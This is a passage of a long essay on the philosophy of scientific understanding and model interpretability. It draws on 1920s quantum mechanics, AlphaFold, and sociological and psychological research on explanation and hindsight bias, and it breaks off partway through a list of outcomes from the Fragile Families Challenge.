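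A false theory can also be intelligible. Suppose someone believes that the coin-toss lamp comes on whenever at least ten switches are up. They can use this theory to conclude at once that raising another switch will never turn the lamp off, even though the theory is wrong about half the time.

De Regt's criterion is harder to apply to the three successful models. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a version that applies to a theory "in one or more of its representations". The network therefore passes, because one of its representations is f(x) = x. Nobody can tell what either lamp will do without looking up the entry or running the program. People can foresee some general facts, for example that the lamp will be on for about half of the combinations and that flipping a switch will change it about half the time. But these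 facts hold for nearly all tables of this size, so they are hardly characteristic of this one. The review also points out that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way. It's hard to see how the two lamps would be, so they are good examples of success without intelligibility, though not a proof.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

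Each of these meanings concerns how well people understand a model. Understanding the world through the model takes more than that. A student could fully understand a version of Newton's law of gravitation that has the wrong constant and still be very wrong about the planets.

De Regt's separate criterion for understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observations and is internally consistent. Understanding in this sense depends on success, because agreement with observations is part of the definition. But the dependence may be weak. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories, made up to fit the facts, seem able to meet all these conditions, especially since de Regt treats agreement with observations as a value that scientists may weigh differently from case to case.

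His criterion also implies that an opaque theory cannot give anyone understanding of the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees. As Beisbart and Räz summarise her argument, people who use a program to calculate factorials lose nothing by not knowing how it works, as long as they know what it calculates. She argues that the real obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about how a model relates to its target. In her example, doctors could learn about melanoma, a kind of skin cancer, from an opaque network that identifies it, if they had good evidence for that link.

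The network in the pool's office supports Sullivan's view. The manager needs to know that its output matches the display, and she would learn nothing more about the display from the four terms. The coin-toss lamp is a harder case for Sullivan. The model is the table the electrician used, so there is no link uncertainty, yet many people would say they don't understand the lamp even with the table in front of them. They may be looking for a pattern that doesn't exist. If so, the model isn't missing anything about the lamp, as we would expect on Watts's view.

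Philosophers also disagree about whether such a table would explain why the lamp is on. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but cannot stop it from being an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from any number of smaller laws that together entail the original. Páez replies that even a long list of facts about particular cases is not a law, and that the learned parameters of a neural network amount to such a list. On Páez's view, the table would explain nothing. Both sides accept that a correct account can be too complex for people to understand, so either position is compatible with success without understanding.

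### Answering what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences about a phenomenon. Understanding attendance at the pool means being able to tell what would have happened in cooler weather, what would happen if the manager raised the price, and how she could attract more swimmers. A person who can make more of these inferences, or more precise ones, understands more. Other people can check how much the person understands by asking questions, and the person's feelings and mental pictures are irrelevant.

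If we call a model interpretable when it gives people this ability, full independence fails, because the inferences have to be correct. The car park rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't help anyone understand what would happen if the staff filled the spaces. The same is true of any model to the extent that it gets the causes wrong. This definition rules out two of the claim's eight combinations, those in which an interpretable model fails to capture causes. *Beyond explanation* defends an account with a similar effect, in which understanding requires a sufficiently accurate model of how things depend on one another.

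A model can be causally successful and still opaque if people must reason without help, since nobody can answer questions about either lamp unaided. But causal success and interpretability nearly coincide if people may use tools. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count external tools as part of reasoning, and they locate scientific understanding in the abilities of a whole community. By this standard, a person with the printed table or the hash program understands the lamp completely, because they can answer every question about what would happen if somebody flipped the switches. The causal model that Richens and Everitt showed how to extract from a robust agent would also meet this standard, however many variables it had, provided that people could run it.

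This result does not refute Watts and his colleagues, who contrasted success with felt understanding, but it does affect how to read the complaint that an opaque model provides no understanding. If the critic has this meaning in mind, we can test the complaint by asking people what-if questions and checking whether the model helps them answer correctly.

Páez agrees that understanding shows itself in successful use, but he denies that it requires true beliefs, because we can verify many statements about what would have happened only by deriving them from a theory that might itself be false. He therefore accepts simplified models that are "true enough" for their purpose. This loosens the connection between understanding and success, but a model that gave mostly wrong answers would still fail that standard.

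### The objection from compressibility

An opponent of the claim can object that the coin-toss table is irrelevant to models that generalise from limited data, because nobody could have learned the table from part of its entries. The electrician tossed the coin separately for each entry, so even somebody who had seen 99% of them could only guess at the rest and would be right half the time. Scientific theories and neural networks must predict cases that nobody has recorded, and they can do this only by exploiting some regularity. A regularity makes a shorter description possible, and people can presumably understand a description if it's short enough.

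Short descriptions are mathematically connected to generalisation. Suppose that some rule with a description of at most 1,000 bits fits the lamp exactly. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ such descriptions. If a rule is wrong about more than 1% of the combinations, its chance of agreeing with m random observations is less than 0.99^m. The chance that at least one such rule agrees with all the observations is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰¹ × 0.99^m, which is below one in 10,000 when m is 70,000. So after observing at most 7% of the combinations, a learner can pick any rule of at most 1,000 bits that fits the observations and be almost certain that it is right about at least 99% of the combinations. The coin-toss table almost certainly has no description that short.

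Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a related idea in his account of understanding. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions much more reliable than chance. On this view, a system understands something about its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks such patterns, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. He cites a 2017 experiment in which neural networks fit randomly labelled data perfectly, as if memorising a table, while the same kind of network generalised well when the data had structure.

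On Freeborn's account, predictive success and understanding are not independent, because understanding requires reliable prediction. He and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would disagree about the coin-toss lamp. A person with the table can answer every what-if question about the lamp, but a system that has only memorised the table has no understanding in Freeborn's sense, because it has compressed nothing. His account is deliberately about the understanding of the predicting system rather than of people, and the system may understand in a way that no human can follow. He argues that the understanding of current networks is usually "fractured", meaning that it is made up of locally reliable fragments and often uses variables that don't match the natural ones.

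*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* comes closer to the objection. It conjectures that if a model appears to have scientific or predictive value, something about it must be explainable or at least partially interpretable. One of its examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is extremely difficult to interpret, but its design uses the fact that parts of a protein that touch tend to have related histories of mutation. The paper also describes a look-up table as having no predictive power for unseen data. That table contains only the data it was fitted to, whereas the electrician's table covers every possible case.

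The hash shows that the last step of the objection is wrong, because a short description need not be one that people can use. The hash's program is short, so the lamp it controls is highly regular by any measure of description length. But that regularity doesn't help anyone predict what the lamp will do. The same paper compares deep networks to pseudo-random number generators, whose output people could predict in principle but not in practice.

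An opponent can answer that nobody could learn the hash from its outputs either. The calculation above assumes a learner that can find a short rule that fits, and no known method would find the hash program among so many candidates. So the hash is not an example of a model that has generalised from limited data.

A different rule for the lamp fills most of this gap. Suppose the electrician makes a list by choosing at random from the 20 switches and the 190 possible pairs of switches. A switch on the list counts if it is up, and a pair counts if both of its switches are up. The lamp is on when an odd number of items count. A computer that knows the form of the rule can almost certainly recover the whole list from 600 random observations by solving linear equations, and can then predict the other million or so combinations without error. The list will have about a hundred items, so nobody can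 tell whether the lamp will be on without going through them. People can still describe the form of the rule, and the physics paper's conjecture may require no more than that. Describing the form is much less than foreseeing the results, but the model predicts perfectly whichever of the two "interpretable" means.

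## The comparison with quantum mechanics in the 1920s

In their 2021 *Nature* paper, Hofman, Watts and colleagues gave quantum mechanics in the 1920s as an example of a model that predicts new situations and captures causes but is hard for people to grasp intuitively. Whether the example works depends on what physicists could predict in those years and what they found hard to understand.

### Matrix mechanics and the hydrogen atom

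Before 1925 physicists could picture an atom. *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (Capellmann, 2016) describes Niels Bohr's 1913 model as similar to a planetary system, with electrons orbiting the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. Classical equations fixed the orbits, and extra rules selected the permitted ones. The model gave the right colours for the light hydrogen emits, but it failed for helium, which has just one more electron.

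Werner Heisenberg gave up the picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001), his leading idea in 1925 was that the theory should contain only quantities that people could in principle observe. What they observe is the light an atom emits when it passes from one state to another. So instead of giving an electron a position that changes over time, Heisenberg used a table with an entry for each pair of states. Max Born realised that these tables follow the rules for multiplying matrices, a kind of mathematics that was much less familiar then than it is now. The order of multiplication matters. If Q is the matrix for position and P the matrix for momentum, then

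QP − PQ = iħ,

where i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. For ordinary numbers the left-hand side would be zero.

In January 1926 Wolfgang Pauli derived the energy levels of hydrogen from these rules. As *Concepts of Symmetry in the Work of Wolfgang Pauli* (2008) explains, he began with quantities that stay constant in a classical orbit. One is the angular momentum, L. Another is a vector that points from the nucleus to the place where the orbit comes closest to it. Call this vector K, after scaling it to the same units as L. In modern notation the derivation takes only a few lines:

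1. For an electron of mass m bound to the nucleus, L² + K² + ħ² = −mk²/(2E), where E is the energy and k is the strength of the electrical attraction.
2. The combinations (L + K)/2 and (L − K)/2 each obey the same rules as an angular momentum. The square of each must therefore equal j(j + 1)ħ², where j is 0, ½, 1 and so on. Since L and K are at right angles, j is the same for both.
3. It follows that L² + K² = 4j(j + 1)ħ², and adding ħ² gives (2j + 1)²ħ².
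4. If we write n for 2j + 1, then E = −mk²/(2ħ²n²), which is −13.6/n² electronvolts.

An electron that drops from n = 3 to n = 2 loses 13.6/4 − 13.6/9 = 1.89 electronvolts and emits light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

Nothing in the derivation describes where the electron is or how it moves. *An Invitation to Algebraic Methods in Quantum Theory* (2026) points out that the derivation doesn't require finding the states whose energies it gives. Pauli did not fully understand the mathematics. He later admitted he had not known that his matrices represented the group of rotations in four dimensions, which is the modern explanation of why the method works.

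Bohr's model had already given the same formula for the red line. But Pauli also calculated how the levels shift in an electric field, or in electric and magnetic fields together, as *The hydrogen atom in electric and magnetic fields* recounts. Once physicists added the electron's spin, matrix mechanics accounted for nearly all the spectroscopic data of the time.

*The quantum and its interpretation* quotes Bohr, who wrote in *Nature* in December 1925 that the "limitation of our usual means of visualization" would at first seem deplorable to physicists. He expected their regret to give way to gratitude for the mathematics.

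### Schrödinger's waves

Ten days after Pauli's paper reached its journal, another journal received a paper by Erwin Schrödinger that solved the same problem with waves. Like a violin string, a wave confined around a nucleus can vibrate only at certain frequencies, which correspond to the energy levels. Schrödinger (1926), in *An Undulatory Theory of the Mechanics of Atoms and Molecules*, gave this as the "intrinsic reason" for the discrete frequencies. In a letter of 3 February 1926, the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld told Schrödinger that his results agreed completely with those of Heisenberg, Born and Paul Dirac (quoted in *Schrödinger’s Wave Mechanics*, 2026).

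Schrödinger considered his wave mechanics better than Heisenberg's matrix mechanics because it was *anschaulich*. The German word literally means "visualizable", but it can also mean "intelligible" or "intuitive". For Schrödinger, a theory was *anschaulich* if it represented observations as continuous causal processes in space and time, and he thought every acceptable theory had to do this. He found matrix mechanics repulsively abstract, and wrote privately that he shuddered at the thought of having to teach it to a young student as the true nature of the atom. Heisenberg told Pauli in June 1926 that the more he thought about the physical part of Schrödinger's theory, the more disgusting he found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wave mechanics seemed for a while to have more support among physicists, and many leading figures preferred it because they could visualize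 it.

Yet the two theories make the same predictions. To see how they are connected, let Q mean "multiply the wave ψ by x" and let P mean "take the slope of the wave and multiply by −iħ". Then QP − PQ turns ψ into

x(−iħψ′) + iħ(xψ)′ = iħψ,

which is Heisenberg's rule. Schrödinger, in *Sul rapporto della meccanica quantistica di Heisenberg-Born-Jordan con la mia*, an Italian translation of his 1926 paper on the subject, called the theories entirely equivalent and said that choosing between them was only a matter of convenience in calculation. The Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The development of quantum mechanics 1925–1927* credits the complete proof to Pascual Jordan and Dirac in December 1926, after preparatory work by Schrödinger, Pauli and Carl Eckart.

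This is good evidence for the claim. Physicists found one of the two theories much easier to make sense of than the other, even though both made the same predictions, so the predictions can't have caused the difference.

The picture that made wave mechanics attractive also turned out to be wrong. Schrödinger took the wave to be a cloud of electric charge, and hoped that a compact packet of waves would travel around an atom like a classical electron. Heisenberg objected that a packet stays compact only in a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on an ideal spring. In an atom, it spreads out. In June 1926 Born proposed that the square of the wave's size at a place gives the probability of finding the electron there. For hydrogen in its lowest state, Born's rule gives a 32% chance of finding the electron within 0.053 nanometres of the nucleus, but it doesn't predict where the electron will be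 found in a particular atom. Physicists kept Schrödinger's equation and mostly dropped his picture. Those who had preferred his theory for its picture had the right equation, but their feeling of understanding came from a false picture.

The equation also led to results that no classical picture could have produced. It incorporates Louis de Broglie's relation, by which a particle of mass m and speed v has a wavelength of h/(mv). For electrons accelerated through 54 volts, the wavelength is 0.167 nanometres. When Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer fired such electrons at a nickel crystal in 1927, they found a strong reflection at 50 degrees, which corresponds to a wavelength of 0.165 nanometres.

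### Heisenberg redefines understanding

In *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics* (March 1927), Heisenberg tried to show that matrix mechanics was *anschaulich* too, starting with a new definition of the term. He wrote that people understand a theory's physical content when they can see its qualitative experimental consequences in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions. His precedent was Einstein's idea that space might be closed, so that a traveller who kept going straight could return to the start. This conflicts with everyday ideas of space, but people can still work out what they would observe.

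Heisenberg then applied the definition to an electron under a microscope. Locating the electron precisely requires short-wavelength light, which changes the electron's momentum by a large and unpredictable amount. The uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum is therefore roughly h. A physicist who understands this can tell without further calculation that halving the wavelength will halve the uncertainty in position and double the uncertainty in momentum.

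They can also predict that an electron will soon be hard to find again after its position is measured very precisely, because the measurement makes its speed so uncertain. Heisenberg calculated that the spread in position of a freely moving particle grows by a factor of √(1 + β²), where β = ħt/(mq²), t is the time since the measurement and q is the initial spread. If q is 0.1 nanometres, an electron's spread doubles in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. For a one-microgram speck of dust located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the spread takes about half a million years to double.

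Heisenberg concluded that since people could think through the consequences of quantum mechanics in this way, they no longer needed to regard it as "unphysical and abstract". Schrödinger could fairly have complained that Heisenberg had changed the question, because none of this supplies a continuous process in space and time. But meeting the new standard is not automatic. In a note added before publication, Heisenberg admitted that Bohr had found mistakes in Heisenberg's own examples. In the microscope example, he had overlooked that light can enter the lens from a range of directions, which is why nobody can work out exactly how hard the knock was.

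### What the physicists failed to agree on

Disagreements about quantum mechanics from 1925 to 1927 had surprisingly little effect on its predictions. The predicted wavelength of hydrogen's red line, for example, was the same whichever side a physicist took. Capellmann reports that much of the physics establishment, including Max Planck and Einstein, was very sceptical of the new theory. Even its supporters disagreed about what it meant. Howard (2004), in *Who Invented the “Copenhagen Interpretation”?*, argues that the single "Copenhagen" view was a postwar invention, for which Heisenberg was chiefly responsible. Heisenberg attributed the uncertainty in quantum mechanics to the disturbance that a measurement causes. Bohr attributed it to limits on what people can meaningfully define, and the two men disagreed for decades.

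The dispute has outlasted all of them. *The conundrum at the heart of quantum physics* (Crease, 2021) cites Steven Weinberg's 2017 complaint that the physicists most comfortable with quantum mechanics do not agree about what it means. Quantum mechanics is therefore a strong example of success without interpretability, if "interpretable" means that people can picture what a theory describes or agree on what it implies is real.

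Quantum mechanics is a weaker example for other meanings of "interpretability", because it was never opaque in the way that a large neural network is. Its basic rules fit on a page, and a physicist could derive the hydrogen spectrum from them by hand, whereas Google's 2022 language model PaLM has 540 billion parameters. Physicists in 1926 couldn't picture what their calculations were about, but they could follow every step. People can't follow the steps by which a neural network predicts a protein's shape, even though the shape itself is easy to picture.

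The contrast is less sharp for larger systems. The Schrödinger equation applies in principle to a whole protein, but nobody can solve it exactly for one, even with a computer. Quantum mechanics can therefore be opaque because of the amount of calculation involved, like the hash that controlled the lamp, but this is different from the opacity that troubled Schrödinger.

The history also suggests that opacity depends partly on people's training. Matrices were unfamiliar to most physicists in 1925, but students now learn them early. Less than two years after his first paper on the theory, Heisenberg could explain its main consequences with an imaginary microscope and a few lines of algebra. His understanding was usable, though his mistakes show that it was incomplete. As with Newton's law, the change in how people saw the theory didn't make it more accurate, so it doesn't count against logical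 independence. But it does undermine any argument from quantum mechanics that people should be content with opaque models, because physicists kept working on the theory until much of the opacity had gone. Nobody knows whether similar practice would make a network of 540 billion parameters usable in the same way.

### Did the theory capture causal structure?

For the example to support the full claim, quantum mechanics must also capture causal structure. Heisenberg wrote at the end of his 1927 paper that quantum mechanics "establishes the final failure of causality", but by causality he meant the law "When we know the present precisely, we can predict the future". He argued that nobody can meet the law's condition, because nobody can know a particle's position and momentum precisely at the same time. This is an objection to determinism, which causal structure does not require. For example,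 a lower ticket price can affect attendance at a swimming pool without fixing exactly how many people come.

A harder problem emerged in 1964, when the physicist John Bell studied measurements on pairs of particles. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart, and each receives one particle from every pair. In each run, they independently set their detectors to 0 or 1 at random, and each detector shows a result of 0 or 1. A run counts as a success if the results match, unless both settings are 1, in which case the results must differ.

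Suppose each result depends only on the setting of that detector and on properties the particles acquired at their common source. Let A₀ and A₁ be the results Alice would get with each setting, and B₀ and B₁ the results Bob would get. Success with all four combinations of settings would require A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁. The first three conditions make all four results equal, which contradicts the last. At most three combinations can therefore succeed, so the average success rate cannot exceed 75%. Quantum mechanics predicts about 85% for suitably prepared particles and suitable settings, and experiments have exceeded the 75% limit.

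An ordinary causal model can reach 85% if Alice's setting influences Bob's result. For instance, the source could send both particles the same random bit. Alice's result is that bit, and Bob's is the same bit, flipped if both settings are 1. Random errors then reverse Bob's result in 15% of all runs. But in real experiments, Alice's setting makes no difference to how often Bob gets a 1. The model reproduces this only if the source produces 0s and 1s exactly equally often. If 60% of the bits were 1s and Bob's setting was 1, he would get a 1 in 57% of runs when Alice chose 0, and in 43% when she chose 1. She could use this difference to send him messages, faster than light if they were far enough apart.

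Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens (2015), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, showed that any ordinary causal model that reproduces such correlations without allowing them to be used to send messages needs fine-tuned parameters, which make an influence cancel out exactly, so that it doesn't show up in the statistics. They found this for models with faster-than-light influences, for models in which something hidden affects the choice of settings, and for models in which the future affects the past without creating causal loops.

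Methods for discovering causes from data normally assume that such coincidences don't occur. If the pool's records showed no connection between temperature and attendance, a statistician would infer that temperature had no effect, not that heat attracts swimmers and also keeps away exactly as many by making buses break down. In the quantum case, some physicists accept the fine-tuning and look for a process that would produce the balance, much as the temperature in a room evens out by itself. Others conclude that the ordinary notion of a causal model needs revising.

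Quantum mechanics still predicts what happens when people intervene. A physicist chooses how to prepare a system and what to measure, and the theory gives the probability of each result. In Bell's case it correctly predicts that changing Alice's setting will not change how often Bob gets a 1.

In another example from his 1927 paper, Heisenberg imagined a beam of atoms passing through two fields, each of which can move an atom from one state to another, and considered what happens if somebody measures the state between the fields. In quantum mechanics, each route from a starting state to a final state has an amplitude, which may be negative. To find the probability of the final state when nobody measures in between, we add the amplitudes and square the sum. If somebody measures in between, we square each amplitude first and then add.

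As an invented example, suppose the atoms have two states and start in state 1. In each field, every passage has an amplitude of 1/√2, except staying in state 2, which has an amplitude of −1/√2. The two routes that end in state 1 each have an amplitude of ½, which add up to 1, while the two that end in state 2 have amplitudes of ½ and −½, which cancel. Without a measurement between the fields, every atom therefore ends in state 1. If somebody measures the state there, each of the four routes has a probability of ¼, so half the atoms end in state 2. Heisenberg insisted that these were physically different experiments, because the measuring apparatus disturbs the atom, and the theory gives the right formula for each.

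The causal part of the comparison therefore holds if capturing causal structure means correctly predicting the effects of interventions on anything physicists can set, such as fields, detectors and sources, but not if it means giving an ordinary causal account of how the results come about. The first reading is closer to the definition used here and is probably enough for the claim. But a theory whose causal interpretation physicists still dispute is an awkward main example of a model that gets causes right.

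### How others have applied the comparison to AI

Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) make the same comparison in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a commentary on the protein-structure network, but draw a more mixed conclusion. They report that the network achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test, where a score above 95 is about as accurate as an experiment. They ask whether such networks will yield insight into how proteins fold or remain powerful black boxes. They note that quantum mechanics also lacked an intuitive picture of the world despite its unprecedented empirical success, and that many physicists were happy to calculate without one.

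Bouatta and colleagues nevertheless warn against dismissing interpretability as a purely philosophical concern, because dissatisfaction with a successful theory has often led to a better one. Leibniz criticised Newton for not explaining what causes gravity, and such criticism influenced Einstein, who set out to avoid action at a distance. Bell returned to the dispute between Bohr and Einstein almost forty years after it began, and his insight helped make quantum computing possible. These are good reasons to pursue interpretability, and they are compatible with the claim that a model's interpretability is independent of its causal and predictive success.

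AlphaFold2 also differs from quantum mechanics in that users can't add a term for a protein's surroundings, the way Pauli could add an electric field to his equations and calculate the result. Bouatta and colleagues describe it as a predictor of the structures that proteins take under the conditions in which they usually crystallise, since most of its training data came from crystals. It doesn't model the experimental conditions, and they suspected that it might miss changes in shape due to individual mutations.

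In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argues for giving up on interpretability, but he does not mention quantum mechanics. He compares the loss of human understanding to earlier blows to human self-importance, such as the discovery that the Earth is not at the centre of the solar system. He thinks asking machines to explain themselves to people may be like trying to teach calculus to a cat. His main example is identifying top quarks, which are unstable particles, from their decay products. Networks trained on simulated data do this significantly better than methods based on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few quantities they understand from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz regards this extra performance as the whole point of using the network, and expects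 the gap to grow.

The quantum case partly supports Schwartz, because physicists gave up a demand for pictures that had seemed essential to many of them. But they found another kind of understanding that suited the theory. Schwartz also suggests that symmetries matter mainly because they make physics simpler for people. That simplicity was very useful in 1926, when Pauli obtained the hydrogen spectrum by exploiting a symmetry he hadn't yet recognised.

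Anna Golubeva, a physicist who works on machine learning, "maximally" disagrees in her reply, *On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva 2022). She rejects the comparison with cats because people build these machines and can design them to be understandable. She also describes a network that classified x-ray images well when they came from the laboratory that had supplied its training data, but badly when they came from another. In an ablation study, researchers removed parts of the input to see what difference it made, and found that the network had relied largely on the laboratory's markers at the edges of the images. Even after they corrected this, its performance varied with the imaging device and the patients' age and ethnicity.

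The x-ray network failed out of distribution, so it is not a counterexample to the claim. It shows only that an opaque model can be bad, which nobody disputes. Golubeva's more important argument is that people who don't understand what determines a model's outputs can use it safely only where they can check the answers by other means. The quantum physicists were in a better position because they knew which assumptions had gone into their equations. Heisenberg, for example, could state in advance that his analysis covered only particles slow enough for relativity not to matter. The users of the x-ray network had no such list of assumptions, and found out about the markers only after it had failed on another laboratory's images.

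## Explanations that make sense but do not predict

Physicists in the 1920s had a theory that predicted well but that many of them could not picture. The other half of the claim is that an explanation can make people feel they understand something but be wrong about causes or useless for prediction. One appealing but false theory is enough to show this, such as the belief that a lamp comes on when most of its switches are up. It is harder to find out how common such explanations are and whether people notice when they have accepted one.

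### Explaining people by imagining their reasons

In his 2014 article, Watts argues that many theories in sociology are versions of a common-sense idea he calls rationalizable action, which is that people's intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities explain what they do. To find such an explanation, researchers imagine being the person, which physicists can't do with electrons. For example, when test records show that some schoolteachers have altered their pupils' answers, researchers may imagine a badly paid teacher who needs better results and is unlikely to get caught, and the cheating then makes sense.

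People use this ability both to predict what a friend will do and to make sense of what she has already done. Watts argues that because the two feel alike, people assume an explanation that makes sense of a past action also identifies its cause. This does little harm in everyday life, because people mostly deal with familiar people in familiar situations and soon find out when they are wrong. Sociologists usually explain the behaviour of strangers or large groups, and get much less feedback.

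Watts gives three reasons why imagination fails in these cases. One is that we fill in some details of a situation without noticing and leave out others that matter. He cites a study in which shoppers bought more German wine when German music was playing, a detail few people would include when imagining a shopper's reasons. Another is that what counts as the outcome can change, as when a missed promotion looks like a failure until it leads to a better career.

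The remaining reason is that the same intentions can produce very different results when people influence one another. Watts illustrates this with a model of riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins once a certain number of others have. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody would join just one rioter, so the riot would end there.

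The two crowds' average thresholds differ by only 0.01. But a reporter who saw what happened would probably describe an enraged mob in one case and a peaceful crowd with a lone troublemaker in the other, and readers would find both descriptions convincing. The outcome is also weak evidence about the people, because a crowd in which everybody had a threshold of 0 would riot just like the first one.

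### A reply from two sociologists

In *Verstehen for Sociology* (2017), Turco and Zuckerman defend *Verstehen*, Weber's term for understanding people's actions from their own point of view. They object that Granovetter's riot model only counts against explanations that treat a crowd as one person. If researchers imagine the individuals instead, they can work out which model of the crowd to use. In a rival model by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, people join when something becomes popular but lose interest when it becomes too popular. Turco and Zuckerman argue that Granovetter's model suits contributions to a public good, whose benefits don't shrink as more people contribute, while Lieberson's suits music and fashion, where people want to stand out.

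In his answer, Watts points out that this rule fails mathematically. Depending on how the benefit grows with the number of contributors, people may become more willing to contribute to a public good as others join, or less willing, or first one and then the other. Suppose it takes five people to lift a fallen tree off a road. A passer-by who sees one person trying to lift it may walk on, because two can't lift it. She will help if she sees four people, and may walk on again if she sees eight. A cleared road is a public good, but she behaves as Lieberson's model predicts. Watts concludes that researchers have to use measurements to find out which model applies. Turco and Zuckerman's rule might still hold in most cases, but one could not see the exceptions from its plausibility.

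Watts goes further in discussing the Beatles' success. A historian might explain it by the band's background in Liverpool, the newly affluent baby boomers and America's need for cheering up after President Kennedy's assassination. Watts says this explanation "cannot be causal", because the event was unique and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. This seems too strong. It may be true that the Beatles would have failed in America without the baby boomers, even if nobody can check. His argument does show that an appealing story still has to be checked, and that researchers can test parts of this one only by asking what those parts imply about other bands.

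### Judging events after learning the outcome

If people can make sense of any outcome, they should also be able to make sense of a false one that they believe is true. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes an experiment that tests this. Fischhoff gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He did not tell one group how the event ended. He told each of four other groups a different ending and presented it as true, although three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

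Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The same comparison gave 21.3% and 38.4% for a Gurkha victory, 32.3% and 48.0% for one kind of stalemate, and 12.3% and 27.0% for the other. The four groups that were told an ending therefore gave those endings a combined probability of 171%, though only one could have happened. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons with four endings each, and in all 24 cases reporting an ending raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

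The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone read the same passage, but the ratings depended on which ending they were given. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who had read that the British won rated it 5.78, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. The first group could easily have used the fact to explain the victory, since officers who learn from defeats may go on to win.

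Fischhoff acknowledged that some of this could be reasonable, since the result of a war is evidence of how strong the two sides were. In a second experiment, he therefore told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how much they would have known. In a third experiment, students overestimated how much other people had known. This tendency is called hindsight bias. It makes an explanation look as if it could have predicted the event, because people who know the outcome underestimate how uncertain it was beforehand.

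FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to replicate the 1975 article. The successful attempt was a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 study concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff in which people judged the results of scientific experiments. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 participants.

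Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, including work on medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. The evidence for it therefore does not depend on the wars and riots in Fischhoff's passages, or on the two failures and one success on the original article, which would look bad on their own. This evidence supports Watts's argument only indirectly, because Fischhoff measured how likely people thought an ending was, not whether they had a satisfying explanation of it.

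### The feeling of understanding as evidence

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured something closer to felt understanding in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again, and the average rating fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking biscuits, and the plots of films.

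This difference suggests that general overconfidence is not the whole cause. People know whether they can name the capital of Brazil because they can try. They rarely try to explain a lock, and may mistake being able to see its parts or use it for knowing how it works. The fall in the ratings also shows that people can correct their sense of understanding when it is tested. But writing an explanation is a fairly weak test, since someone could write a fluent but completely wrong account of a lock and become more confident.

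In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout generalized from research of this kind, arguing that hindsight bias and overconfidence can produce a sense of understanding whether or not an explanation is right, so the feeling is a poor reason to accept one. On his view, a good explanation describes the causes accurately, even if no one finds it satisfying. Henk de Regt replied in 2004 that scientists still need intelligible theories, because they could not use unintelligible ones to construct explanations. De Regt's point is about the ability to use a theory, so it is compatible with Trout's argument about the feeling of understanding.

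The strength of Trout's conclusion should depend on the feedback people get. A locksmith's feeling that she understands a lock is probably some evidence that she does, because she has learned from many locks that failed to open. Fischhoff's students had never predicted the outcome of a colonial war and found out whether they were right. Historians and sociologists know far more, but they often lack this feedback too. The experiments therefore support a conclusion about untested feelings of understanding better than the claim that a sense of understanding is never evidence of anything.

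### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Social scientists have many explanations of why some children do well and others badly. Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues tested how well anybody could predict such outcomes in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams also received outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes that the organisers had withheld for other families.

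There were six outcomes:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, meaning perseverance
- the family's material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills
- whether the family had been evicted
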